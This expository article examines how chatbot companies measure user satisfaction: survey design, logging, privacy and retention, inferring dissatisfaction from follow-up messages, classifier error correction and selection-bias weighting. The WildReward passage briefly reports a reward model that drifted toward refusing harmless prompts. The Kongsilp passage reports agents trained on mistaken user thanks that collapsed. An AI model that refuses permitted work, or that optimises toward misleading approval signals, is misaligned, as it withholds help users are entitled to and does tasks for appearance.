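A card that appears unprompted reaches people who would never look for a feedback button, and they may be less happy than those who do. Garg and Johari cite a study of Airbnb in which getting more guests to leave reviews led to more negative reviews. Moving a survey to a more prominent place can therefore lower the score even if the service hasn't changed.

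Experiments outside chat suggest that the wording of a question also affects people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short routes in a driving game and asked which they preferred. Changing only the question shifted their choices towards the rule the researchers intended, but only in some settings. The paper also cites studies in which annotators sometimes overrode their own judgement when they believed their answers would train a system. A button labelled "Help train our model" might therefore record how people want future models to behave rather than how well this one did.

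Survey research has found that some people have no opinion until someone asks for one, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies this finding to the human feedback used in training. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey can greatly change the spread of answers, and answers without a real opinion behind them don't predict behaviour or stay the same over time. According to the paper, people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. The problem is more serious for value-laden or ambiguous requests, including many that matter for alignment.

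### A forced choice and a separate question

Arena's four buttons combine two judgments in one vote. A visitor who presses "both are bad" can't also record which answer was less bad, and one who picks a winner can't record that it was useless. It would be better to ask first "Which answer is better?", with only A and B as options, and then whether the better answer was acceptable. A team can then track the models' ranking separately from users' standards.

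A second question requires another click, and some people will leave after the first. The software should still save their first answer. Analysts also have to remember that people who answer both questions may be unusually patient.

A forced choice makes people guess when they see no difference between two responses. Suppose a new model wins 60% of the votes that pick a winner, and 35% of voters would press "tie" if they could. If those voters have to choose and do so at random, the new model's share drops to 0.65 × 60% + 0.35 × 50%, or 56.5%. The team would then need about 58% more votes to be as sure that the new model was ahead as it would be with a tie button. But if the would-be ties lean just 55 to 45 towards the new model, the forced choice needs slightly fewer votes. A team can find out which case applies by showing the tie button to a random half of its users for a week.

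A bad question for the acceptability judgement would be "How would you rate the accuracy and helpfulness of our improved assistant?", answered with one to five stars. It presents the improvement as a fact and combines two qualities in one score. Users often can't judge accuracy, and it isn't clear whether they should rate the last answer or everything since they signed up.

A better question is "Could you use the answer above for what you needed?", although it still measures only whether the answer seemed usable. The options could be "Yes, as it is", "Yes, after small changes", "Only after major changes", "No" and "I can't tell yet". The team should decide in advance which options count as acceptable, and report the "I can't tell yet" responses separately, because a rise in those might mean that users are asking for things they can't check.

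### The event record

Whatever the user clicks, the software has to save enough context for an analyst to interpret it months later. Each missing field rules out a particular analysis:

| Field | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Ratings from before and after an update end up under one name, so nobody can compare the releases |
| System prompt version | The team blames the model for a change in its instructions |
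| Answer position | Analysts can't check whether the answer on the left wins too often |
| Chance of being asked | Groups that the company surveys more often count for too much |
| Time | Analysts can't line up a drop with a launch or an outage |
| Language | An influx of users in a poorly served language looks like a worse model |
| Task | A shift towards harder requests looks like a worse model |

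It is easy to forget to record the chance that a user was asked for feedback, because it is a detail of the survey rather than the conversation. In Claude Code, users can set this chance anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose two groups have 1,000 sessions each, and the survey appears in 10% of the first group's sessions and all of the second's. Everyone who sees the survey answers it, and satisfaction is 80% in the first group and 60% in the second. The raw average is 680 out of 1,100, or 62%, but the true average is 70%. An analyst can recover the true average by counting each answer from the first group ten times, but wouldn't know to do so if the chance of being asked hadn't been recorded.

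The record should also include the exact wording of the question, the order of the options and whether the rating covers a response or a conversation. Dismissed surveys should have rows too, so that analysts can calculate what share of surveys received a rating.

Voting sites have to record how they chose each pair of models. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) finds that random pairs account for 72% of the votes that picked a winner in compar:IA's data. In another 19%, users had chosen the two models themselves, so they knew which models were competing, though the site hid which was which. The paper also keeps only the last decisive vote in each conversation, because a few users had voted more than once, and this requires votes from the same conversation to share an identifier.

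Privacy promises can conflict with keeping a full record of each rating. Anthropic says that Claude Code's rating prompt records only the rating and stores no session data. Taken literally, this would exclude even the model version, which Anthropic would need to compare releases. Anthropic may mean only that it doesn't store the conversation.

### Consent and retention

On most other products, a user who presses a thumb sends more than a rating. As of August 2026, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumb on one ChatGPT response allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. The applicant who gives a thumbs-down to a comment about their cover letter may also share the employment history they pasted in earlier. In the Playground, OpenAI's site where developers test models, users who press thumbs-down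 can choose to share the conversation up to that point, but only if their organisation has enabled this.

Anthropic also collects the whole conversation when a user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, it stores the conversation for up to five years and may train on it. It removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and it leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user has copied that content into the chat. It also keeps feedback from business customers for up to five years and may train on it, although by default it doesn't train on their conversations.

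In the Gemini app, Google can collect more than the conversation that the user rated. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), turning off the Keep Activity setting normally limits storage to 72 hours. If someone with the setting off sends feedback, though, Google collects the last 24 hours of their chats, including uploads and any data from connected apps. Human reviewers read this material, and Google keeps what they have reviewed for up to three years, disconnected from the account. Workplace and school users of Gemini Notebook are exempt from human review even if they rate a response thumbs up or down, according to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*.

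Claude Code asks for a rating and for permission to share the transcript separately. After the rating, Anthropic may ask, "Can Anthropic look at your session transcript to help us improve Claude Code?" Nothing leaves the user's computer at this step unless they select "Yes". The software then removes recognisable API keys (passwords for other services) but uploads source code unchanged. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months and says it can't use them to train its models. A user who types the /feedback command instead sends the full conversation, which Anthropic keeps for five years.

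Asking for the rating and the transcript separately is fairer to users, who can rate a session without sharing their code. It also makes the ratings more complete, because a lawyer or nurse who can't share a conversation can still report that it went badly. But the team gets fewer transcripts to read, and the people who agree to share may work on less sensitive things than those who refuse.

The other privacy protections also limit what analysts can do. If a company removes user IDs without replacing them, a hundred thumbs-down from one angry person look like a hundred unhappy people. A random code for each rater, like the one in Arena's log, solves this, but it lets the company link one person's ratings over time.

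Retention periods determine how far back a team can regrade sessions. If a company with a six-month limit like Claude Code's changes its definition of a false refusal in November, it can regrade a session that a user shared in October, but it has only the rating for one shared in March.

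## Inferring feedback from what users do and write next

Few users click thumbs up or down, but when they continue a conversation, their next message often reveals what they thought of the last response. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) compared these two kinds of feedback using nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant used by Google's developers. In a sample of 372 developers and about 36,000 turns, the developers clicked thumbs up or down on 0.6% of turns, while a language model detected approval or annoyance in about 8%.

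This extra feedback is mostly negative, with about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. Nam and colleagues suggest that people often have to complain to get a better answer but don't need to praise a good one. A team can therefore track how often users express dissatisfaction, but it can learn very little from a lack of praise.

### What an action might mean

Each of the usual signals has at least two plausible readings:

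| What the user does | Usual reading | Competing reading | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | The response missed the point | The user has worked out what they want | Whether the new wording adds anything |
| Corrects the response | The model made an error | The user is wrong, or left something out earlier | Checking the facts |
| Regenerates the response | The first answer was poor | The user wants several versions | Which version they keep |
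| Copies the text | It was good enough to use | They want to check it elsewhere | Whether they return with the same problem |
| Edits the text | It needed repair | It was close enough to be worth repairing | How much they change |
| Changes the subject | They gave up | They finished | Whether they return to the old subject |
| Leaves | They gave up | They got what they came for | Whether they ask again later |
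| Says thank you | The response worked | They are being polite about a failure | Whether they could check the result |

A user's exit is especially hard to interpret. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for finding the causes of failures in AI agents' conversations, counts an abrupt exit as explicit dissatisfaction, along with a thumbs-down. That may suit an agent halfway through a long task, but in ordinary chat most people leave without saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) found a goodbye in only 23.2% of conversations with the chatbot Cleverbot and 11.5% with an app called Flourish, and short conversations were the least likely to have one. Users leave silently both when the first answer is complete and when they have given up. A metric that treats silent exits as failures could therefore get worse when a new release answers more questions at the first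 attempt.

Conversation length has the same problem. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones, so a company that counts longer conversations as engagement may be counting negative ones.

### How a language model labels the next message

Suppose the chatbot tells the job applicant that their cover letter is too long, and the applicant replies, "No, the employer asked for two pages." A typical system turns that reply into a verdict like this:

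1. Software pairs each user message with the response before it and drops the opening message, which has no response to react to.
2. It separates what the user wrote from what they pasted. Nam and colleagues' model often mistook pasted error messages for anger, so they had a model extract the human-written part of any message it had labelled negative, then scored that part again.
3. A prompt gives a language model the conversation, a list of categories with definitions and usually a few examples. The model returns one label per message.
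4. A second prompt looks for complaints that shouldn't count against the response.
5. The team divides the messages labelled as dissatisfied by all the messages that follow a response.

Many researchers take their categories from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend's *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). The categories are repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and correcting it, pointing out an error without correcting it, asking for clarification, and giving praise. The applicant's reply belongs in the second category. The model also needs a "no feedback" option, because most messages just continue the work.

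Because of its first step, this method can't infer feedback from the third of conversations at Google that contained only one user message.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) show in *WildReward* why the fourth step matters. They used WildChat, a log of conversations that people shared in return for free access to OpenAI's GPT models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, their labelling model classed 82% as neutral, 17% as negative and 1% as positive. Some of the negative messages came from users annoyed that the model had correctly refused a sensitive request. Peng and colleagues fixed about 572 such labels while building a dataset of 186,000 examples, on which they trained a reward model.

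After fixing those few labels, the smaller version of the reward model correctly preferred a refusal on 90.4% of sensitive test prompts, up from 28.5%. However, it preferred the helpful answer on only 72% of harmless prompts, down from 97%. The correction seems to have replaced a strong bias against refusals with a milder bias towards them. A team that counts complaints should therefore report those about refusals separately.

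### Checking the labels against people

To check the model's labels, researchers have people read a sample of the same messages without help from the model. In *Reading Between the Lines*, two authors each labelled 50 messages per category. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.72, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After they resolved their disagreements, the model's labels matched theirs for 75% of messages (85% of the negative ones and 69% of the positive ones). *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports over 87% agreement between manual reviews and a model's satisfaction scores.

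These figures show that a model reads messages much as another person would, but that person may not know how the user felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used conversations in which ChatGPT users had themselves marked the responses that dissatisfied them. Of 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a response. The study tested how well various models could identify those messages. A model's score is roughly the share of its flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds, so random guessing would score 17.8%.

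GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it was given only the user's message. The best result, from a small model trained on the same dataset, was 33%. When GPT-5.1 was also given the chatbot's response, its score fell to about 20%. Saito and colleagues think it misclassified natural changes of subject as annoyance, as when a user pasted an unrelated line of code after an explanation. Dissatisfaction could also look like an ordinary request. One dissatisfied user had asked for an Instagram bio and then wrote only "SHORTER".

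The dataset is small, and a better prompt might improve the results. But a model's judgments can closely match those of human readers and still miss much of what users felt, because the readers miss it too. The metric measures the dissatisfaction users express, so its trend can change if they become more or less outspoken.

### Whether reactions are worth learning from

Three studies tested whether these reactions contain enough information to improve a model. The results also matter for measurement, because if training on a reaction teaches a model the wrong thing, that reaction is probably a poor measure of the response's quality.

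In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked whether it helps to know what users objected to. They took responses that users had complained about from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log of Chatbot Arena conversations. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite these responses, once using only the original request and once using the complaint as well. They then trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on each set of rewrites.

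Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Vicuna trained on WildChat scored 6.86 out of 10 with the complaints and 6.38 without. On WildBench, where the questions are about five times as long, including the complaint lowered scores in all four comparisons. Mistral trained on WildChat scored 31.8 with the complaints and 51.7 without. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that complaints teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when a request already states everything the user wants.

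Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such feedback has seemed too noisy to use because of problems with the grading. They planted errors in good answers, such as deleting the condition from a database command so that it erased every account. Models then revised the answers with or without a simulated user's complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with the complaint and 86.3% without it, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 80.8% with it and 49.2% without it. Even a complaint consisting only of the word "wrong" helped a little.

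When the test was repeated on 1,000 complaints from real conversations, Gemini's rate rose from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%. Yet when a stronger Gemini model compared the two revisions, it tended to reward polish over fixing the problem, and usually preferred the revision made without the complaint. When only the revision made with the complaint had fixed the problem, the stronger model chose it 34% of the time for Gemini's answers and 54% for Qwen's.

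The results on planted errors are more convincing than those on real conversations, because human annotators agreed well with the model that decided whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.81). On real conversations, agreement was weak (0.24). Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training, but they didn't train any models to test this.

This means the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare rewrites directly, and those made with the complaint usually scored lower than those made without it. Biased grading could well explain that. The trained models' results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and complaints helped on one of them. The bias would have to be stronger on difficult questions. There is some evidence for this, as Gemini 3 Flash was worse at recognising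 a fix when it couldn't have made the fix unaided.

The studies also differ in which complaints they used. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only those that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question, which was 47.9% of them. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a vegan recipe would be better for that user but not for most people who ask for pasta. Liu and colleagues made no such distinction. A team measuring releases should probably make this distinction, or at least count the two kinds separately.

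Both studies focused on complaints. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) shows how using thanks as feedback can go wrong. Kongsilp had a small language model buy products in a simulated online shop, then trained it every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

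Kongsilp then replaced that judge with a second model that read only the request and the simulated shopper's reaction. An early version counted messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as success, and three of its five runs collapsed after the first night of training. A later version first checked whether the message clearly judged the result. It misread 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as success, down from 15.8%, but it also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70%). Four of its five runs did nearly as well as the true-outcome runs for two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22 for reasons Kongsilp doesn't know, although at least 90% of what they learned from was still correct.

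Reading users' replies carefully couldn't help when the users were mistaken. In a simulated customer-service job, customers couldn't see the database that showed whether the agent had done what they asked. The second model correctly understood their thanks as sincere, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. The share of test tasks completed by the larger of the two agents fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell, to 13%, when the judge knew the true outcome, so mistaken thanks can explain only part of the decline.

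All of Kongsilp's users were simulated, and real people may be blunter. But Liu and colleagues also had reasons to distrust praise. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. Across the three studies, a specific complaint about something the user can check seems to be the best evidence. Thanks are weak evidence unless the user has seen the result, which is a reason to prefer later signals, such as a returned product or a repeated request.

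### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Even a good classifier makes mistakes, and a team that knows how often can correct for them. It needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of dissatisfied messages that the classifier flags, and specificity is the share of other messages that it correctly leaves alone. The rate it reports mixes correct flags with false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

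Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes the formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests and applies it to language models that grade answers. If a classifier flags 8% of messages, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%.

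It is easier to see why with 10,000 messages. If 400 of them are dissatisfied, the classifier flags 320. It also flags 5% of the other 9,600, which is 480. That makes 800 flags, and most of them are false. (The "true" rate is still only what the human labellers would have reported, so the correction can't recover dissatisfaction that they missed.)

The formula works only if the classifier's sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Liu and colleagues' GPT-4o-mini detector didn't meet this condition on conversations where they had labelled every message after the first, because it flagged 36% of the messages that contained feedback and 47% of those that didn't. With such a detector, a rise in flags would suggest that feedback had become less common. Fixing this requires a better prompt or model.

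Rare behaviours are hard to measure even with a good classifier. In the example, the classifier flags 5% of satisfied messages, so it would flag 5% of all messages even if nobody were dissatisfied. The observed rate is only three percentage points higher, so a small error in the specificity can change the estimate substantially. The true rate is 1.4% if the specificity is really 0.93 and 6.5% if it is 0.97.

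The team has to estimate these error rates from human-labelled messages. With 500 labelled dissatisfied messages and 500 others, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 6%, however many messages the classifier processes. Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity, so further labelling should go mainly to messages that aren't dissatisfied. *AuAu* (2026) applies the same correction to a measure of authoritarian answers and includes this uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the labelled examples along with the test tasks.

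This gets worse as the behaviour gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) works through a case in which 0.1% of items break a rule and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. About half of its flags are false. Low sensitivity causes the opposite problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored live transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of the known types of failure. The judge reported a rate of zero on one set of conversations, and no formula can recover the number of missed failures from that zero.

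### Keeping the classifier the same across releases

When a team compares two releases, the classifier's errors cancel out only if it makes the same errors on both. Suppose the true rate of dissatisfaction stays at 4%, but the new release apologises more warmly, so users complain more gently and the classifier's sensitivity drops from 0.80 to 0.60. The classifier now flags 7.2% of messages. If the team corrects this figure with the old error rates, it will report that dissatisfaction has fallen to 2.9%.

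In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had language models grade biology answers from Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma even further behind, by 33 points, with a confidence interval that firmly excluded zero. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's.

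A different correction, based on hand-labelled answers for each model separately, ranked the models correctly but overstated the better model's lead at about 15 points. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model and publishing both, along with a confidence interval for the difference in judge quality. To compare releases this way, people would have to label some reactions to each new version.

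The classifier also has to stay the same, including its model version, prompt and threshold. If a team replaces the classifier in the example with one whose specificity is 0.97, the share of flagged messages drops from 8% to 6.1% on the same conversations. That drop would look like an improvement of nearly a quarter on a release chart.

When a team changes the classifier, it should run the new one on the stored conversations from earlier releases and recompute the metric for those releases. It should also run the new classifier on messages people have already labelled, to measure its error rates without more labelling. If the company has deleted the old conversations, the team can run both classifiers on current ones for a few weeks to see how much the change shifts the metric.

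## Correcting for who rates and which responses get rated

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 responses in a month and 90% of them satisfy the people who asked. If 0.5% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 3% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the company receives 4,500 thumbs-up and 3,000 thumbs-down. Only 60% of the ratings are thumbs-up, even though every user rated honestly. Statisticians call this error selection bias. It arises because rated responses differ from unrated ones.

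The next month the model is the same, but only 2% of dissatisfied users press the button, perhaps because they've decided that nobody reads the feedback. The company now receives 2,000 thumbs-down, and the thumbs-up share rises to 69% with no change in quality.

The arithmetic is simpler in odds, the number of good outcomes for each bad one:

odds of a thumbs-up = odds of satisfaction × (satisfied users' rating rate / dissatisfied users' rating rate)

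In the first month this gives 9 × (0.5/3) = 1.5, or three thumbs-up for every two thumbs-down. In the second it gives 9 × (0.5/2) = 2.25. An analyst who sees only the clicks can't tell which part of the right-hand side changed. If the ratio of the two rating rates had stayed the same, the rise in the thumbs-up share from 60% to 69% would have meant satisfaction rose from 90% to about 93%. So even when the chart shows the correct direction, it can exaggerate the size of the change.

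### Which way the bias runs

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports that the thumbs-up share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. By the formula above, the whole rise could be explained by dissatisfied users becoming 39% less likely to rate, relative to satisfied ones. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the data can't rule it out. The researchers drew about 43,000 ratings from each full month, so their totals don't show whether people were rating more or less often. They also warn that raters select themselves, and they found that the share of rated conversations about software development shrank.

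The thumbs-up share can understate or overstate satisfaction, depending on whether unhappy users rate more or less often than happy ones. Hong and Potteiger (2026), in *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, found signs that unhappy customers rated less often in 8,880 customer-support chats and calls at a consumer-goods company, only 6% of which were rated. A language model estimated satisfaction from every transcript on a five-point scale. Its estimates averaged 3.62 for the rated conversations and 2.91 for the rest, perhaps because people who give up don't stay for the survey.

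The size of that gap is uncertain. Hong and Potteiger could check the model only against customers who had left a rating, and for those customers its scores correlated with the actual ratings at about 0.65. When the model scored a conversation far too low, it was usually because the customer was happy with the service even though the problem hadn't been solved. If unrated conversations ended without a solution more often than rated ones, part of the gap could come from the model scoring them too low.

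Which responses get rated depends on the kind of conversation as well as the mood. Han and colleagues found that hearts on Meta's chatbot cluster in recommendations, personal writing and conversations where people bond with the AI, and that users often leave one as they say goodbye. A reward model trained on hearts also sometimes gave correct refusals lower scores, and filtering the training data barely helped.

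Thumbs ratings may miss serious failures altogether. In user tests described in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026), people readily used the thumbs for unhelpful or irrelevant answers. When an answer seemed harmful, some looked for another way to report it instead, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. A company that tracks harm therefore has to count reports made in other ways too.

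### Asking people at random

The company can correct for this most directly by choosing which responses it asks about. Suppose it picks 10,000 at random and shows each user a short question. If 30% of satisfied users and 40% of dissatisfied users answer, it gets 2,700 positive answers and 400 negative ones, or 87% positive. That is three points from the true 90%, while the thumbs ratings are off by 30 points.

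Random selection removes the bias in who gets asked, but people still decide whether to answer. The estimate improved mainly because the two groups now responded at similar rates, but the company can't observe those rates. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, the survey shows only that satisfaction is between 27% (if all of them were dissatisfied) and 96% (if none were). For the original thumbs ratings, the same calculation gives 0.45% to 99.7%. Raising the response rate narrows the range, so it's often better to ask fewer people and follow up more with each one.

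### Weighting the answers

Analysts can also give more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), researchers had records on every scientist they contacted, including field, publications, citations, career length and earlier engagement with AI. Within each field, they used these records to estimate each person's chance of responding, then treated this estimate like a recorded chance of being asked. The method assumes that, among people with the same records, what someone would answer doesn't affect whether they respond.

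That assumption is false in the chatbot example, and weighting doesn't change the result. If all the users look alike in the company's records, each gets the same estimated 0.75% chance of rating. Every rating then counts about 133 times, and the thumbs-up share is still 60%.

Another method, called post-stratification, divides responses into groups, such as topics or countries, and averages the groups' scores, weighted by each group's true share of traffic. This corrects the error that arises when, for example, coders rate more often than people who want recipes. But it needs the same assumption within each group.

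Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested how much this matters. They took 10,232 answers from a public dataset, sorted them into 18 topics and treated GPT-4's scores as the users' true verdicts. By those scores, about 62% of the answers were satisfactory. They then simulated users who were more likely to rate when dissatisfied, by a factor that varied by topic up to a set maximum. The table gives each method's error in percentage points.

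| Maximum factor | Raw thumbs-up share | Weighted by topic | With assumed rating rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Topic weighting was almost perfect when dissatisfaction had no effect on whether users rated, but it removed only about a third of the error when the effect was large. Morandi and Viswanathan explain why a more sophisticated weighting could not do better. For each topic, the company can count how many responses users rated and how many of those ratings were positive. It needs to know the share of users who were satisfied, the rating rate of satisfied users, and the rating rate of dissatisfied users, and many combinations of these three numbers fit the same two counts. In the chatbot example, a model that satisfied only 60% of its users would also get 4,500 thumbs-up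 and 3,000 thumbs-down if both groups rated 0.75% of the time.

The last column of the table adds outside information by assuming that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about two and a half times as often, with some room for error. In 50 repetitions with a maximum factor of 10, the method's 95% interval always contained the true value, but it was typically 40 points wide.

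This is a fair demonstration that knowing the rating rates would solve the problem, but it's less convincing as a method for finding them. The 7% is the middle of the range from which the simulation drew satisfied users' rating rates. For a real product, Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that half of users are satisfied and estimating the rates from the counts of thumbs. In the chatbot example, this would make dissatisfied users a third less likely to rate than satisfied ones, when they are actually six times as likely. Putting those rates back into the formula gives a satisfaction of 50%, the same number that was assumed. Morandi and Viswanathan say the shortcut does little harm if true satisfaction is between 30% and 70%, a range they call wider than is reasonable for any commercial product, but they also cite a deployment where they put true satisfaction at 83%.

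A small set of independently judged responses is a better source. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 responses drawn at random and find 900 of them satisfactory. Comparing that result with the thumbs ratings implies that dissatisfied users are about 5 to 7.5 times as likely as satisfied users to rate a response. The company can use that ratio to correct the thumbs ratings for weeks or topics in which the reviewers read too few responses. The reviewers may disagree with users, though. The ratio can also change with a new release, so the team has to repeat the review.

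### When weighting makes things worse

Weighting can also add bias, as Auerbach (2025) shows in *How many federal employees are not satisfied?* with an invented workplace. Half the staff are dissatisfied, but only 47% of survey respondents are. Supervisors make up half the staff but 90% of respondents, so an analyst would naturally weight the answers to match the staff. Among respondents, 50% of supervisors and 20% of other staff are dissatisfied, so weighting lowers the estimate to 35% and increases the error from three percentage points to 15.

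Weighting by supervisor status is risky because satisfaction helps determine who becomes a supervisor. For chatbot companies, weighting by subscription or frequency of use carries the same risk, because people who like a chatbot are more likely to pay for it and use it every day. Country and language are safer because the model's quality can't change them.

Auerbach's real-world example is a yearly survey that the US government sends to more than 1.7 million employees. In 2022 about a third answered, and 31% of those said they weren't satisfied with their organisation. Weighting by agency, age, sex, location and other characteristics raised the figure to 34%. Auerbach thinks the true figure was about 20%, because the share of dissatisfied answers fell from just under 35% on the first day to just under 27% six weeks later.

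Suppose 20% of employees are dissatisfied and, on any given day, they are twice as likely as the others to answer. At first they give a third of the answers. But because they tend to answer sooner, their share of the employees who haven't yet answered shrinks, and by the time a third of all employees have responded, they give only about 26% of each day's answers. This matches the observed decline well. If 34% had really been dissatisfied, satisfied employees would have had to become steadily more willing to answer as the weeks went by, for no obvious reason.

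The estimate depends on that ratio staying fairly steady, and nobody has checked it against the employees who never replied. Auerbach did find the same pattern in 2018 and 2023. A company could use the method for an emailed survey that stays open for several weeks, but it wouldn't work for a thumbs button, which most people press immediately or not at all.

### Keeping a standing panel

A company could instead recruit a fixed group of users who agree to rate a random selection of the responses they receive. Because they have committed to rating every selected response, a bad answer has less influence on whether they rate it. The company also knows who they are, so it can see who has stopped rating.

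The bias then comes from who joins and who stays. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 81.4% of the people who finished a long survey about chat assistants used one every day, compared with 28.7% of those who finished only part of it. Average satisfaction with ChatGPT was 3.83 out of 5 among those who finished and 3.50 among those who stopped early. The difference was not significant, but only 20 of the people who stopped early had rated ChatGPT.

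Dissatisfied users are also more likely to leave the product. Among the Google developers whom Nam and colleagues followed, those whose messages were more negative in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to come back in the next four. At Meta, a rise of ten percentage points in a new user's first-day thumbs-down ratio was associated with 7% lower odds of being active in the second week. A panel that only includes current users will therefore lose some of its unhappiest members, and its average score can rise for that reason alone. Ordinary thumbs ratings have the same problem, because users who leave after a bad release no longer rate responses.

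The company can reduce this by continuing to survey panel members who stop using the chatbot and by adding new members at random. New members also help show whether the old ones have become harder to please.

Panels need a target population too. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants and weighted their answers to match the user population, whose make-up it estimated from adoption rates by age and education. It did not weight to all American adults because that would have made the sample look more like people who don't use AI. A company has better records of its own users, but it still has to choose between counting each person equally and counting each response equally, which gives heavy users more influence.

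### When the tasks change

Even if every user rated every response, the overall score could fall while the model got better at everything. In this invented case, a new release attracts more programmers:

| | Old release: share of responses | Old release: satisfied | New release: share of responses | New release: satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 80% | 90% | 50% | 92% |
| Coding | 20% | 60% | 50% | 66% |
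| All responses | 100% | 84% | 100% | 79% |

Satisfaction rose by two points for writing and six for coding. Overall satisfaction still fell by five points because coding, which is harder to get right, grew from a fifth of responses to half. If the analyst applies the old mix of writing and coding to both releases, the new one scores 86.8%, which is higher than the old one.

The size of the improvement depends on the mix. With the new mix, the old release would have scored 75%, so the gain is four points instead of 2.8. When scores rise on one task and fall on another, the mix can determine which release scores higher overall. The team should choose the mix before it sees the results, and publish the score for each task beside the total.

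A fixed mix also can't correct for changes inside a category. If programmers give a better release harder problems, the coding score may fall although the model has improved. Automatic sorting can also leave answers out. Morandi and Viswanathan's software couldn't place 49% of the answers in any topic, and they dropped those answers. If unusual requests are harder to sort and also go badly more often, a score based on the rest will be too high.

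### Whose preferences the sample contains

Missing ratings would matter less if people who never rate wanted the same things as people who do. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that model rankings differed by region. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the answers. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States, a small Llama model ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model ranked seven places higher in Africa.

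Some of this is probably chance, because the researchers also found that rankings based on 100 random participants were very noisy. The topic also mattered, since the small open model Zephyr did well when people raised controversial topics but not when they could talk about anything, and Claude 2 did the reverse. Kirk and colleagues had asked for conversations about values and controversy, where people disagree most, so the differences are likely to be smaller for everyday requests.

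They also simulated choosing a single model for everyone by letting small samples of Americans or Britons pick their favourite, then checking how the rest of the country rated it. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. Americans as a whole tended to be worse off when only men chose than when a representative sample did. A sample of 100 white Americans appeared to choose better for the population on average than a representative sample of 100, but the model it chose was worse for non-white people. An overall average would have hidden this, so a team should report scores by group even when the average looks good.

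Country is a crude way to describe these differences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as travel advice, and chose among four answers. Three of these expressed different values, for example religious tradition, secular reasoning or a balance of the two. Preferences varied widely within every country. Weighting a sample by country therefore won't help much if, for example, all the Brazilians in it are young programmers in São Paulo.

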